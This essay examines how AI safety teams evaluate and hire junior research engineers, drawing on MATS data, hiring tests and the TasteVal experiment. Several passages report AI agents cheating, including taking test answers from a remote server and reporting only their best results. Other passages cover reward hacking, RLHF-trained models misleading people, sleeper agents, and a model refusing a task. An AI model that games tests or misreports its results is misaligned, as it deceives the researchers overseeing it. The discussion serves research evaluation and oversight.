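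The balance changes later on, when a paper's conclusion may depend on several results. If it needs four and the errors are independent, the chance that all four are right is 24% with Kit and 81% with Noor. The senior researcher on the invented team could check everything, but at an hour per result, checking Kit's work would take 10 hours a week, half the time the senior has.

### What speed can hide

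Careless testing does the most damage in a field where few ideas work. Suppose 10% of ideas are good, and a test passes 80% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones. Then 64% of the ideas that pass are good. If carelessness raises the 5% to 20%, only 31% are good, even though the junior has more apparent successes to report.

Bugs are the simplest cause of misleading results. By Perez's criterion of getting things to work, when a good collaborator tries to make a number go up, it goes up. This criterion is a good defence against bugs that hold the number down, because the engineer keeps looking until the problem is fixed. But if a bug pushes the number up, the engineer sees success and stops looking. Code review or reading the outputs can catch that kind of bug.

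Weak baselines are harder to see in the code. A baseline is the ordinary method a new one has to beat, and an engineer who spends a week tuning the new method and ten minutes on the old one will probably find an improvement. In Perez's scheme this falls under day-to-day direction, which includes choosing the approach and the measurements and has only 10% of the weight. A supervisor can ask how long the junior spent on each method.

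Selective reporting would count against a junior under communication, if the supervisor knew about it. Perez's advice on attitude probably does more to discourage it than the 5% does. He tells juniors that every experiment is a win if the team learns something, and that when another group publishes the same idea first, its results can confirm the team's own. A junior who believes this has less reason to leave out failures. The advice is slightly at odds with a criterion that rewards making numbers go up, so a supervisor might also ask how many variations the junior tried and look at a random sample of outputs.

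A correct program can also produce a misleading result. *Alignment drift*, a set of project notes meant partly for novice research engineers, describes a plan to train a Llama model on ordinary data and measure whether it becomes more misaligned as training proceeds. A positive result could mislead if training has "fried" the model, meaning it has badly degraded the model's abilities, because a broken model may give bad answers for reasons unrelated to its goals. The notes suggest checking for this with MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam. The check is easy to run, but the junior or their supervisor has to think of it.

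### Errors in published safety papers

Supervisors miss things too. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) studied whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model better at convincing people that it is right when it is wrong. People judged the model's answers under time limits of roughly 3 to 10 minutes.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll then went through the code. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they conclude that major bugs may have produced much of the evidence. They argue that the bugs made the training unrealistic and very prone to reward hacking, in which a model earns reward through a flaw in the set-up without doing the task. When they fixed the problems in one experiment, they found no support for the original claim. They still accept that training a model on human approval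 gives it an incentive to mislead people.

If they are right, the bugs pushed the results in the direction the paper predicted, and an expected result gives a supervisor little reason to open the code. The case suggests that a project needs someone to read the code even when its supervisors are experienced. It isn't evidence against juniors in particular, because an author list doesn't show who wrote which lines.

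Chandna and his co-authors spent far more than 25 hours on the work. AI agents may be reducing the effort such checks take. A reader of the forum version, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to search the original code, and it reported truncated inputs and a few possible bugs in the training algorithm. The reader had not confirmed them.

In an older case, Redwood Research was trying to build a filter that would catch every passage in which a language model described an injury. It reported that contractors using its software could find a passage that fooled the filter in 13 minutes, with about a thousandth of the effort of waiting for one to turn up. A reader objected that the contractors would also have found such passages without the software. Redwood ran that baseline and found that the software made them about twice as fast. *Principles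 for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications*, a plan for a team that would repeat safety experiments, cites the project as an uncontroversial example because Redwood itself admitted that parts of the first write-up were misleading.

Other results are true but narrower than they look. MINT's *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes work by Karvonen, Marks and colleagues on "activation oracles", language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In one test, the oracles recovered 21% of the secret words hidden in a model, compared with 4% for the best rival interpretability method. In August 2026 Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues extended a project from the London research programme LASR Labs and reported that the oracles do significantly worse without a safe base model. That could matter a great deal to someone inspecting a model they already distrust.

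It is unclear how common such problems are. *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications* predicts that most replications will find that everything works apart from at most two minor issues, and its author thinks influential papers are rarely just wrong. The author expects that more often the main claim will be true in some sense but the paper will leave out a limitation, such as an effect that appears in only one family of models or a weakness that is visible in the code but not mentioned in the text. The author made this forecast before the team had started, but after spending more than 50 hours discussing the plan with others.

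A failed replication can also be the replicator's fault. The planned team would write each experiment from scratch as the paper describes it, then ask the original authors for help if it didn't work. Sometimes the reason for the failure is still unclear after that. Many later experiments failed to reproduce the main finding of the "sleeper agents" project, that hidden bad behaviour can survive safety training. One minor contributor to the project has said he doesn't fully understand why. Outsiders can't run the most obvious check because the original models are not public.

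### What other teams look for

Apollo Research, which tests other companies' AI models for safety, puts truth-seeking first among its values, ahead of getting results and solving problems together. It has good reason to, because a mistake could lead a developer to release a dangerous model. Its advert for an *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer* also asks for people who give and take constructive feedback. Members of that team lead their own projects while a manager advises, so Apollo probably gives direction more weight than Perez does for a beginner.

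Apollo lists its values without weights, so we can't tell how it would choose between Kit and Noor. Its engineering guide allows for rough work. According to Hughes and Perez, the guide separates an "individual sprint mode" from a "standard mode", which is similar to their own distinction between de-risk mode and extended project mode.

Noor would have a clearer advantage on Shah's team at Google DeepMind. A first version that works by the next morning is worth much less there, because changing Gemini can have unexpected side effects, which Shah described to Wiblin. An engineer on that team might spend a month on one change and still be doing very well.

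Speed seems to matter at least as much in interpretability, which Perez leaves out. A supervisor in that field who commented on the guide by Hughes and Perez called getting things done fast "super important". But when an experiment runs in seconds, a second check takes almost no time, so a fast engineer has less excuse for carelessness.

### Credit for building and checking

Perez lets collaborators work more independently if they have, for example, two or more papers as first or joint first author. The Center for AI Safety asks applicants for several conference papers. Authorship therefore affects what juniors can do next, and they are bound to think about it when deciding how to spend the week.

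Safety teams seem to have no common rule for when an engineer becomes an author. FAR.AI promises authorship in its advert, while Anthropic's interpretability advert doesn't mention it. Kirgis, Templeton and Conerly all became first authors after doing much of the building, but in each case the work clearly belonged to one paper.

Credit is harder to assign for software that many papers use. Suppose a junior spends 80 hours on a tool that saves five people on other projects 30 hours each. The field gains 70 hours, but the junior's own paper falls two weeks behind, and none of the other teams has an obvious reason to add the junior as an author. A junior who needs a paper to get a job would be sensible not to build the tool. The other five will then each write a similar one, probably with less care and with different bugs.

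Perez's criteria partly fix this within a project. Under implementation speed, he rewards people who improve tools that are slowing everyone down, and the last 5% covers necessary but unexciting work. Across projects, people who build tools mostly just get thanked. Hughes and Perez, for instance, thank Niels Warncke for a program that runs many fine-tuning jobs in parallel. They also tell newcomers that contributing to shared tools is good preparation for a job somewhere like Anthropic. That makes sense given how much Jones valued pull requests, but an employer that counts papers won't notice these contributions.

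Replication seems like a good job for a junior engineer, because the work is already scoped and the expected result is known. But a junior who spends two months confirming that a paper is right has little to put on a CV, even though the finding is useful. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that independent verification should earn at least as much reward as original discovery, because a safety claim that nobody has challenged may be a single point of failure.

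One commenter on *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications* doubted that neglecting replication matters much, because a finding will attract scrutiny anyway if it becomes important enough. The author replied that by then other researchers may have built on it. The commenter asked for a recent example in which an early replication would have saved a lot of work, but the only one given was the Redwood case, which is not recent. The argument for rewarding replication is plausible, but the size of the benefit is a guess.

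### When agents write the code

Perez published his weights before coding agents could do much of a junior engineer's implementation. A reader of *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* later asked whether the emphasis on getting ideas to work quickly still made sense, since anyone with an agent can now run many experiments. The reader thought the hard part was keeping the right direction and recognising which results matter.

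The criteria remain more useful here than one might expect. If agents make Noor as fast as Kit, and both score 9 for implementation speed, Noor's total rises from 6.1 to 7.9 while Kit's stays at 6.8. Speed still has 45% of the weight, but it no longer distinguishes them. Perez's notion of speed also includes some judgement that an agent doesn't automatically supply, such as seeing that a much smaller experiment would answer the question.

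Counting experiments becomes a worse measure of a junior engineer's work when AI agents run them. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, from August 2026, describes agents that looked for ways to correct ten faults in models. For one fault, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), 98% of the methods the agents proposed used the same published technique, training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. A junior overseeing these agents could report hundreds of experiments that test variations of one idea.

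Agents also cheat. Anthropic had found that Claude sometimes took the answers to a test from a remote server or reported only its best results, so it used another Claude model to read about 1,600 records of the agents' work. That model found attempts to cheat in 39 of them (2.4%). At that rate, a junior who oversees 100 runs a week should expect attempts to cheat in two or three, plus any that the model misses. An engineer like Kit, who seldom reads outputs, would pass those runs on to the supervisor as valid results.

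Code is harder to read for someone who didn't write it. Liu observes in *The Engineering Foundations in Empirical AI Safety* that the person named as the author of agent-written code often acts more as its reviewer, and has only a superficial understanding of how it behaves in unusual cases. A supervisor may ask why a number looks odd and find that nobody in the meeting knows. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) raises a more serious worry, that research done largely by agents could look compelling while containing errors that both people and agents miss. Much alignment research involves vague questions whose answers are hard to check, so adding reviewers may not be enough.

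According to a passage quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic's Claude Code team used to ask whether a person had read the code, and now asks what could go wrong with a change and which check, human or automated, would catch it. Claude has reviewed and corrected most changes at least once before a person looks. A supervisor could reasonably judge a junior researcher in the same way, by whether they knew what could go wrong and which kind of check was needed. An automatic test can catch a script that drops half the data, but a person has to decide whether a count of changed answers measures what the team cares about. A faulty experiment may just produce a believable number, so mistakes are easier to miss in research than in software, where they tend to annoy users.

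By late 2025 some employers were already asking for research taste, but it is less clear how juniors can acquire it. Osmani (2026), in *Earning taste and judgment*, says that almost all of his own came from thousands of repetitions of routine programming, which agents now do. He says juniors will have to acquire it deliberately. Osmani is writing about software in general, but the problem looks much the same in research. A supervisor who rewards speed above all gives juniors a reason to hand agents the tasks they would have learned from.

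A partial remedy comes from the guide by Hughes and Perez, who ask what result they expect before they run an experiment. If a junior writes down each prediction and the reason for it, then after a few months the supervisor can see how often the junior was right and whether that is improving. Running more experiments doesn't raise the share of correct predictions, and a surprising result prompts someone to look for a bug before the result reaches the slides. A junior could ask an agent for the predictions, so the supervisor would do well to ask for some of them in the meeting.

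## How candidates are selected and what selected cohorts produced

The people who select juniors have an application form, a few scores and perhaps an hour's conversation to go on, far less than a supervisor has after three months of seeing a junior's updates, plots and mistakes. MATS received 2,203 applications for its summer 2026 programme and made 126 offers (5.7%), according to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*. *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now* reports that MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022.

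### What each method measures

| Method | What happens | What it mainly measures |
|---|---|---|
| Timed coding test | The candidate solves set problems against the clock | Speed and accuracy on problems that someone else has specified |
| Take-home task | The candidate works alone for a few hours on something close to the job | Building and debugging under fairly realistic conditions |
| Research brainstorm | The candidate designs an experiment aloud | Scoping |
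| Talk on past work | The candidate explains and defends a finished project | Whether they understand the decisions behind it |
| Work trial | The candidate does the job for days or weeks | Execution, and how well they fit the team |
| Reference | The employer asks someone who has worked with the candidate | Months of real work, as judged by the referee's standards |

A timed test would probably rank Kit, the fast and careless engineer in the previous section, above Noor. The problems on such a test have definite answers, so a candidate never has to notice that a believable number is wrong.

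Interviews come closer to testing that. Yong and Joseph, a former research fellow and a programme manager at the nonprofit Constellation, describe the questions safety teams ask. In a brainstorm, a candidate might be asked how to test whether a model has adopted a value or only learned to act as if it had. There is often no correct answer. A good candidate explains how they understand the question and what they would need to know, proposes a concrete first step and admits what they are unsure of, while a weak one recites the right concepts.

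Some interviewers also ask which problems are neglected, then push back to see whether the candidate yields only to good arguments. This is meant to test research taste, but Yong and Joseph note that it may partly test whether the candidate's taste matches the team's. When candidates give a talk on past work, interviewers ask what they would do differently and which experiment should come next. Someone who only carried out instructions would find these questions hard, so the talk can reveal details of a candidate's role that a paper's list of contributions leaves out.

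### How well the methods predict performance

Psychologists measure a selection method's validity by the correlation between candidates' scores and their later job performance, on a scale from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect). In 1998 the standard summary gave work samples, in which candidates do a piece of the job, a validity of 0.54. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) lowered that estimate to 0.33 in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*.

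They did so because of range restriction. The people an employer hires are more alike than the people who applied, which makes the correlation among them smaller, so researchers scale it up to estimate the figure for all applicants. Earlier summaries took the size of this correction from studies of applicants and applied it to studies of existing employees, which made up about 80% of the total. The correction is usually far too large for those studies.

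The revised figures below come from *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). The last column converts each validity *r* into the chance that the higher-scoring of two random candidates is the better worker. That chance is ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π if scores and performance both follow bell curves.

| Method | Validity | Chance of picking the better of two |
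|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 64% |
| Job knowledge test | 0.40 | 63% |
| Work sample | 0.33 | 61% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | 56% |
| Years of experience | 0.07 | 52% |

In a structured interview, every candidate gets the same job-related questions and interviewers score the answers by fixed rules. A research brainstorm could be run that way. But Yong and Joseph say that safety interviews vary from team to team and are less standardised than those for ordinary software jobs, so many may be closer to unstructured interviews. The validity of structured interviews also varies a lot, and is below 0.18 in about one setting in ten.

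None of these figures comes from AI safety, and they fit juniors imperfectly. Sackett and colleagues point out that work samples and knowledge tests don't generally suit entry-level jobs whose skills people learn after they are hired. A junior safety engineer can already program but has yet to learn research, so a coding sample tests only the programming part of the job. Years of experience, which many safety employers ask for, predict job performance barely better than chance. That result is an average across many occupations, and the difference between no experience and four years may matter more than that between ten years and fourteen.

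### The coding test at MATS

In 2024 yams and colleagues wrote that if two people get the same score on CodeSignal, a commercial coding test, the one who finishes sooner is the stronger Iterator. They also wrote that if two postdocs have spent equal time in academia, the one with substantially more papers or code contributions of the same quality is the better Iterator. Selection mattered a lot to MATS because its main research phase lasts only ten weeks. It preferred applicants who were already "90 percent of the way there" to fast learners starting from scratch.

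MATS (2026) later compared applications with what happened afterwards, in an unsigned analysis meant to improve its own selection. The coding test predicted who got in but not how well they did. The figures are in MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*

| Programme | Chance that an accepted applicant had outscored a rejected one | Correlation between score and mentors' later ratings |
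|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024–25 | 71% | −0.11 |
| Summer 2025 | 70% | −0.18 |
| Winter 2026 | 78% | +0.02 |

MATS calls this a robust finding and suggests dropping the test or giving it less weight. The evidence is a little weaker than that because mentors rated only the people who got in. Suppose the test had a validity of 0.33 among all applicants, and MATS admitted the top 10% based on the sum of their test score and another equally useful quality unrelated to coding. Anyone admitted with a low test score would then be unusually strong in the other quality. Among those admitted, the correlation would fall to about 0.08, which is too small to distinguish from zero in a cohort of 70. However, the three cohorts together average about −0.09, which is lower than this selection effect would easily explain, so the test is probably a poor guide to how someone will do under a mentor. MATS analysed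 scores, not completion times, so the 2024 claim about speed remains untested.

Other parts of the application did little better. In *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, everything MATS had recorded about applicants explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings in the same three cohorts. Some of that is luck, since eight useless features would appear to explain about 12% of the variation among 67 people on average. MATS concludes that an application can identify people who are unlikely to succeed, but that ranking the best applicants is largely guesswork. Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues likewise found that, among students training to be both doctors and scientists, no measure from the application predicted performance on the programme or later research effort.

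Mentors' ratings are a rough measure. Mentors score fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its aims, but a single overall impression accounts for 60% to 70% of the variation in those scores. The average rating stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 in every cohort from summer 2024 to winter 2026. *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now* lists mentors' ratings among the measures that have consistently risen, which is hard to reconcile with those averages. Fellows may have improved while mentors came to expect more of them.

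### Take-home tasks that AI can do

A take-home task can resemble the job more closely than a timed test, but AI can now do many take-home tasks. In early 2024 Anthropic began asking candidates for its performance engineering team, which makes AI models run faster, to speed up a program on a simulated chip. They had four hours and could use AI tools. Tristan Hume, who designed the test, wanted a task that didn't require specialist knowledge and had enough depth that even strong candidates wouldn't finish. Hume reports in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* that more than 1,000 people have taken the test and dozens of them now work at Anthropic.

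The first version of the test seems to have worked. One early candidate scored far above everyone else, joined, and soon found a way around a compiler bug that was blocking a launch. Several of the team's best engineers came straight from undergraduate degrees, and Hume says the test gave Anthropic the confidence to hire them. This is some of the best evidence for hiring juniors from any large lab, although speeding up code has a much clearer measure of success than alignment research does.

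By May 2025, more than half of the candidates would have scored higher by handing the whole task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 then beat almost everyone within the time limit. For the second version, Hume started the problem at the point where Opus 4 began to struggle and cut the time limit to two hours. That version lasted several months, until Claude Opus 4.5 reached the pass mark in under an hour and matched the best human score within the two hours.

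Hume didn't want to ban AI, partly because a ban would be hard to enforce and partly because engineers use it at work. If he asked candidates to do much better than Claude, they would always be catching up with what Claude had already done, because people spend about half of the two hours understanding the task. He next tried a problem based on a difficult piece of his own work, but Opus 4.5 solved that as well, probably because many engineers had written about similar problems.

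The third version consists of odd puzzles in a programming language with very few instructions. Candidates get no debugging tools and must decide how much time to spend building their own. Early scores matched the quality of candidates' past work. Hume was sad to lose the realism, which he wrote "may be a luxury we no longer have." He published this account in January 2026, when his team's real work was mostly hard debugging, designing systems and checking that they were correct, which he found difficult to test in a few hours. Models have improved so much since then that the puzzles may already need replacing.

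MATS faces the same difficulty with judgement. In 2026, 393 applicants took a written test of research taste in which they assessed an imaginary research direction. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that mentors listed 47% of those with the top grade as people they wanted, compared with 12% of those with the bottom grade. MATS flagged another 24 applicants for misusing AI. Their average score was 64.2, almost the same as the top group's 64.4, so the score alone would not have identified them. Nobody yet knows whether the test predicts how fellows perform, because the analysis came out before mentors had rated that cohort.

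Different selection methods can also rank the same people differently. Anthropic and OpenAI give some MATS applicants a five-hour research engineering task. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports a correlation of only 0.05 between scores on this task and MATS's own application scores among the 87 applicants who completed it. These applicants had already passed several rounds of selection, so the figure for all applicants would probably be higher. Even so, someone who just misses one programme may do well at another that uses a different test.

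### References and work trials

The employers MATS interviewed in late 2025 most trusted their own experience of working with a candidate, or that of a trusted colleague, and valued it above credentials, interviews and even papers. They gave little weight to ordinary academic references, because "every professor says their students are brilliant", and much more to references from safety researchers whose standards they knew. Some suggested that fellows should leave with a standard evaluation from their mentor, covering qualities such as research taste, speed, communication and independence.

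MATS's records support this only in part. *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* reports that mentors wanted 19.6% of applicants who had a referee from an AI safety organisation and 7.2% of those who didn't. But *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?*, also from MATS, found that once on the programme, fellows with such a referee were rated only slightly higher, at 7.65 compared with 7.31. Knowing about the referee added nothing to the application reviewers' own assessments. That comparison covers one cohort of 86 people and records only where the referee worked, so a detailed report from a mentor could still be very informative.

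Relying on references from trusted colleagues also makes it harder for newcomers to get in. A programmer who has spent fifteen years at a bank may have excellent references, but none from anyone a safety team knows. To get such a reference, they first need a placement, which is one reason fellowships have become a route to jobs.

Some employers told MATS that a three-month fellowship is often too short to separate independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would let them see four or five times as many people but produce less research. These requests are compatible, because a month may be enough to find out whether someone can get things done on a particular team, while independence shows only when the first plan has failed and nobody has supplied another. But if each person on trial took 3 senior hours a week, like a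 junior on the invented team, trying out five people for four weeks would take 60 of the 80 hours that team's senior has for all supervision and research in that time.

Even a long trial can mislead. Lawrence argues in *Evaluations of new AI safety researchers can be noisy* that poor performance in a job or trial is a stronger negative sign than a rejected application, but that people often do badly in one role and well in a similar one. One commenter was fairly mediocre in three safety internships before finding that interpretability suited them.

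### What the cohorts produced

In late 2021 Redwood Research and Lightcone Infrastructure advertised a three-week bootcamp to teach machine learning engineering to people interested in alignment. They planned for about 20 participants, including students, young professionals and people already working in the field. About 500 people applied. Redwood raised the number of places to 30 and told rejected applicants that many of them had seemed very promising. This was in the same months that Jones was reporting a shortage of engineers.

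The closest thing to a published retrospective is a paragraph in the advert for the next bootcamp. In it, Redwood Research reports that 28 people took part, that they rated the course highly, and that "several" were now working full-time on alignment. Redwood doesn't say how many of them were already doing so before the course.

In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes and reported that 78% of those who replied were working on alignment, 49% in jobs or internships and 29% independently. It also reported that 68% had published alignment research, most commonly as a post on the forum LessWrong. Only 72 alumni (46%) replied, so the share of all alumni working on alignment could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the others were, to 90%, if all of them were.

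MATS's publication tracker avoids some of this problem because it doesn't depend on who answers a survey. The figures below combine fellows who left after the main programme with those who stayed for an extension, using the counts in MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*

| Programme | Fellows tracked | Published at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 75 | 76% |
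| Winter 2024–25 | 73 | 77% |
| Summer 2025 | 96 | 59% |
| Winter 2026 | 87 | 14% |

The fall is mostly because the winter 2026 fellows had only just finished and had had little time to publish. In the first three of these programmes, 75% of fellows who stayed for the extension had published, compared with 61% of those who didn't. Those who stayed had more time and funding to finish their work, and perhaps better projects to begin with.

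The first cohort of Anthropic's own fellowship started in March 2025. Anthropic planned to take 10 to 15 people, mainly mid-career professionals, for six months, and wanted each of them to finish with a paper as first or joint first author. It later reported that over 80% of that cohort had produced papers and over 40% had joined the company. By the second half of 2026, the programme had been shortened to four months and more than 200 fellows had taken part. Anthropic now says that over 65% have published work from their fellowship and over 35% of past fellows have joined full-time. The newest fellows have had less time to publish, so the lower figures don't show that quality has fallen.

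Fellows don't need a PhD, published papers or machine learning experience, so many of them are junior in the sense used here. Their projects are also senior-directed, because mentors pitch the ideas and fellows choose one and shape it with the mentor's help. MATS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Megastream* describes a similar arrangement, which also usually ends in a first-author or joint first-author paper.

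### Why these figures don't show what juniors added

The hiring figure is the most persuasive of these. Anthropic hired a large share of the fellows after watching them work for months, which is stronger evidence than a survey answer. It shows that some of them were good, but not that the fellowship made them good or that their projects would have stalled without them. A programme that takes one applicant in eighteen, as MATS does, starts with people who would probably have done well elsewhere. In the 2024 survey, 30% of MATS alumni said they would have come without a stipend, and people that motivated may well have found another way into the field.

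When MATS asked alumni what would have happened without the programme, about 78% said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened, but that figure combines two different answers and relies on alumni guessing what they would otherwise have done. One thought they might have become a better engineer by staying in their old job, where the technical problems were harder. MATS reports that when it asked again in 2025, 32 respondents credited the programme with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their CV, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a mentor's reference. A fellowship therefore works partly by helping employers find people who were already capable, which is useful but adds less to the field's capacity than training does.

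It is also unclear how to divide credit for a paper when the mentor supplied the idea. The mentor might otherwise have given it to an employee, pursued it later or never pursued it, and the cohort's publication count is the same whichever is true.

Publications also differ enormously in value, but a count gives them all equal weight, even a forum post that nobody used. After the spring 2024 extension, 75% of scholars had published "in some form", which according to MATS could mean a paper, a forum post or a collection of code. One Anthropic fellow developed a method that needs only a handful of examples to block whole classes of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), and Anthropic made it a key part of the protections on its commercial models.

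### A comparison that would help

None of these programmes has published a comparison with similar people who didn't get in. The data for one mostly exist, because programmes keep their applicants' scores. Someone just above the cut-off is probably much like someone just below it, especially if MATS is right that ranking good applicants is largely guesswork. Researchers could therefore look up both groups 18 months later and estimate

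outcome = *a* + *b* × (score − cut-off) + *τ* × admitted + error

Here *b* accounts for higher-scoring applicants tending to do better anyway, and *τ* is the jump in the outcome at the cut-off, which is the effect of getting in. The outcome could be whether an applicant has a job in AI safety, which researchers can often check from public profiles without a survey.

This design needs a small change for MATS, because each mentor or group of mentors ranks their own applicants. Researchers could compare the last person who got an offer from each list with the first who didn't, so that both had applied for the same kind of project. In summer 2026, MATS put 63 applicants on a waiting list. If half of such people would work in AI safety anyway, even a comparison of all 63 with all 126 who received offers could reliably detect only an increase of at least about 21 percentage points. Pooling three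 cohorts of that size would lower this minimum to about 12 points. The method measures the effect only on borderline applicants, and the programme may have a larger or smaller effect on the strongest ones.

This would show how a fellowship affects a junior, but measuring how the junior affects the research requires comparing projects. Mentors could each list several ideas they would be glad to supervise, and the programme could randomly choose which to offer to fellows. A year later, reviewers who didn't know which projects had fellows would judge what had come of each idea, and the mentors' records would show how many hours they had spent on it. If most of the ideas without a fellow had been carried out anyway, the fellows had mainly saved other people's time. If most had not, the shortage of people to carry them out was real. The programme could also give some of the remaining ideas to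 mentors working only with coding agents, to find out what a junior adds that an agent doesn't.

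## Experiments that separate execution from the choice of experiments

Nobody seems to have run a trial like that or otherwise randomly assigned junior engineers to alignment teams. The nearest substitutes replace some of the people with AI. In one experiment, a coding agent does all the execution while people and models take turns deciding what to run. In others, agents do a whole research project, or programmers get AI help on only some tasks.

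### One coder for everyone

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) splits research between two roles. A Researcher decides which experiments to run and interprets the results, but can't write or run code. A Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, carries out each experiment and reports the numbers. The Researcher is either a human expert or a model under test, and the Coder isn't told which.

The Coder has to follow the Researcher's description exactly. If an important detail is missing, it reports the gap instead of guessing, and it is not allowed to explain results or suggest what to try next. Other models read every description and report to enforce these rules. Without these rules, a capable Coder could fix a bad plan unnoticed, and the Researcher would get the credit.

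Each of the eight tasks has a numerical score, and a run ends after 40 hours of computing on a single H100 GPU. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret so that no model can train on them, but they published one they didn't use. In it, the Researcher picks 500 million tokens of training text for a small language model from about 5 billion tokens of raw web pages in nine languages. The pool contains 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin and only 12 million of Zulu, but the two languages count equally towards the score. The Researcher has to decide how often to repeat the Zulu pages, how to filter out spam, and which of these questions to settle first.

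The 24 experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each was paid to read up on the subject for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, and none could use AI to design or interpret experiments. At least two attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for the models. Jaffe and Sherburn then calculated

compute multiplier = expert's computing hours ÷ model's computing hours

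where both figures are the hours needed to reach the same score, namely the final score of whichever run did worse. If the expert needed all 40 hours to reach that score and the model needed 20, the multiplier is 2. The method works only for runs of roughly similar quality, so they compared the weakest models with GPT-4 and converted the results.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier | 95% interval | Final score (best expert = 1) | Experiments proposed per run |
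|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15 to 4.37 | 1.14 | 24 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75 to 3.70 | 1.09 | 24 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77 to 3.02 | 1.13 | 25 |
| Best expert on each task | 1 | | 1 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45 to 1.78 | 1.01 | 23 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.06 to 0.21 | 0.53 | 44 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.22 | 85 |

Every Researcher had the same Coder and the same computing budget, so the very large differences in their results come almost entirely from how well each one chose and interpreted experiments. GPT-4 proposed more than three times as many experiments as Opus 5.5 and got far less out of them. This is the best available evidence that good execution can't make up for poor choices. The model of a team's constraints missed this because it counted experiments per week as if they were all equally useful.

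#### Research taste in people and models

The result also counts against the idea that only humans will have research taste. Opus 5.5 matched the best expert with less than half the compute, at an average cost of $282 per run compared with $9,123 for the experts. The comparison gives the experts some advantage, because it compares a model's average over six runs with the best of several experts. However, there are only eight tasks, Opus 5.5 refused to do one of them, and the multipliers often differ by orders of magnitude between tasks. Opus 5.5's lead in final score is also much smaller than its lead in efficiency.

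Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident about the trend than about any one model. The best models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3 months since, though their final scores have not accelerated in the same way. In late 2025, employers were also telling MATS that they wanted Iterators with extreme research taste, because they expected AI to take over execution. Juniors who took that advice focused on a skill in which models were about to improve very quickly.

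The experts were still better than Fable 5.1 at judging whether a result meant anything. The strongest of them began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. Checking results against run-to-run variation is the habit that made Noor, the careful engineer in the invented pair, valuable, and a junior can learn it in an afternoon.

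Models also chose experiments better when they reasoned for longer. Opus 5.0 had a multiplier of 0.58 at its lowest reasoning setting and 1.29 at its highest. Jaffe and Sherburn then required it to write 200,000 tokens before it could sit idle during an experiment. It began to predict results in numbers and list conditions for abandoning a run, much as Hughes and Perez advise people to say what they expect. This requirement raised its efficiency by another estimated 38%, with an interval from a 14% loss to a 118% gain.

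In a separate test, models predicted the scores of 1,173 experiments from written descriptions and the results of earlier experiments in the same run. A simple baseline is to predict that each score will equal the previous one. The best models have closed about half the gap between that baseline's accuracy and the best accuracy that random variation allows. A person or model that can reliably predict a result doesn't need to use compute to run the experiment.

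#### Handing an experiment to someone else

Separating the two roles seems to do little harm to performance. When Opus 4.8 did both jobs itself, its multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when it had to go through the Coder. Working alone, it carried out about three times as many training runs and did no better. It was also slightly more likely to chase random variation in the score.

The experts needed practice at handing work over. In their best attempts, the monitoring model rejected an average of 5.6 descriptions per run. Across all the experts, three-quarters of the rejections were for leaving something out, and the rejection rate fell by 69% between the first ten hours of computing and the last ten. A human junior would probably have filled many of those gaps unprompted or asked the expert about them. Jaffe and Sherburn designed *TasteVal* to rule out that kind of help.

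#### What TasteVal leaves out

*TasteVal* assigned every problem and supplied a score that showed whether each experiment had helped. Most alignment questions have no such score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score and the scoring method in four of the tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop isn't statistically significant with so few tasks, and the experts never attempted this version, so the result doesn't show that people cope better than Opus 5.0 without a score.

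The tasks didn't reward originality much either. None of the 540 submissions from models, and none of the experts' submissions, contained a component that was new to the literature. Of the experts' submissions, 72% combined known parts and 20% followed an existing recipe. The models and experts were both good at choosing among known methods, which is a large part of empirical work but perhaps not the part that Wentworth and Africa think is missing.

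*TasteVal* also can't show how juniors compare with seniors, because all 24 people were experts in the subject of their task. The same setup could test this by giving juniors the same Coder. If they got nearly as far as the experts, their lack of research experience would matter less than employers assume. If they did much worse, the difference would measure what supervision has to supply.

### Agents that do the whole project

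When agents choose the experiments for a more open question, they do much worse. In the Princeton project, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The agents completed all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either question. The papers' original authors graded the results and rejected both.

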